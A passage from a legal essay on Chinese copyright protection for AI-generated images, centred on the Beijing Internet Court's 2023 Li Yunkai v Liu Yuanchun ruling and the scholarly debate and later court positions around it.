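By the next major case, the public could make pictures by typing a description. In *Li Yunkai v Liu Yuanchun*, which Lin (2025) discusses in *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China*, the Beijing Internet Court ruled on 27 November 2023 for a man whose AI-made picture someone else had posted without permission. According to Cao Bo (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径* ("Copyright protection for AI-generated content and its conflict with knowledge production"), the plaintiff made a first image from prompts, then revised it several times by adjusting the settings and the prompts, including prompts for what to leave out. The court found his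 original contribution in those choices.

Accounts of the facts vary. Chen Yuwen (2024), in *以中國大陸地區AIGC第一案為視角談人工智能及其生成物的著作權法問題* ("Copyright problems of AI and its products, from mainland China's first AIGC case"), describes the picture as an artistic portrait of the plaintiff, made with an AI camera app. According to the court's description, quoted by Wan and Li, the plaintiff set up the model as he needed and chose the final image. That fits Cao's account better than Chen's.

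Like Yi, the court was willing to protect an AI-made picture, but it based the protection on what a person did during its making and gave the right to the user. Under Yi's approach, the picture could have been a work even if the plaintiff had typed only one word, and the right would have centred on the owner of the system. Wan and Li reject the ruling because they think even many rounds of prompting are not creation.

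Cao says that a later case over an image called 伴心 followed the same reasoning, and that both the courts and legal scholars now lean towards protection. He opposes this trend and would instead protect people who select and arrange AI output into a compilation, let others use such compilations under a licence fixed by statute, and compensate the people whose writing trained the models. Under his proposal, an editor who chose the poems for the Xiaoice book could have copyright in the selection, but nobody would own the individual poems.

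In its September 2026 opinion, the Supreme People's Court left open whether AI-generated works are copyrightable, endorsing neither Yi's objective standard nor the Beijing court's focus on the user. No known citation shows that Yi's article influenced that opinion or any of the three judgments. A brief search found no later statement by Yi on generative AI, training data or authorship, so it is unclear whether he would still give the right to the owner.
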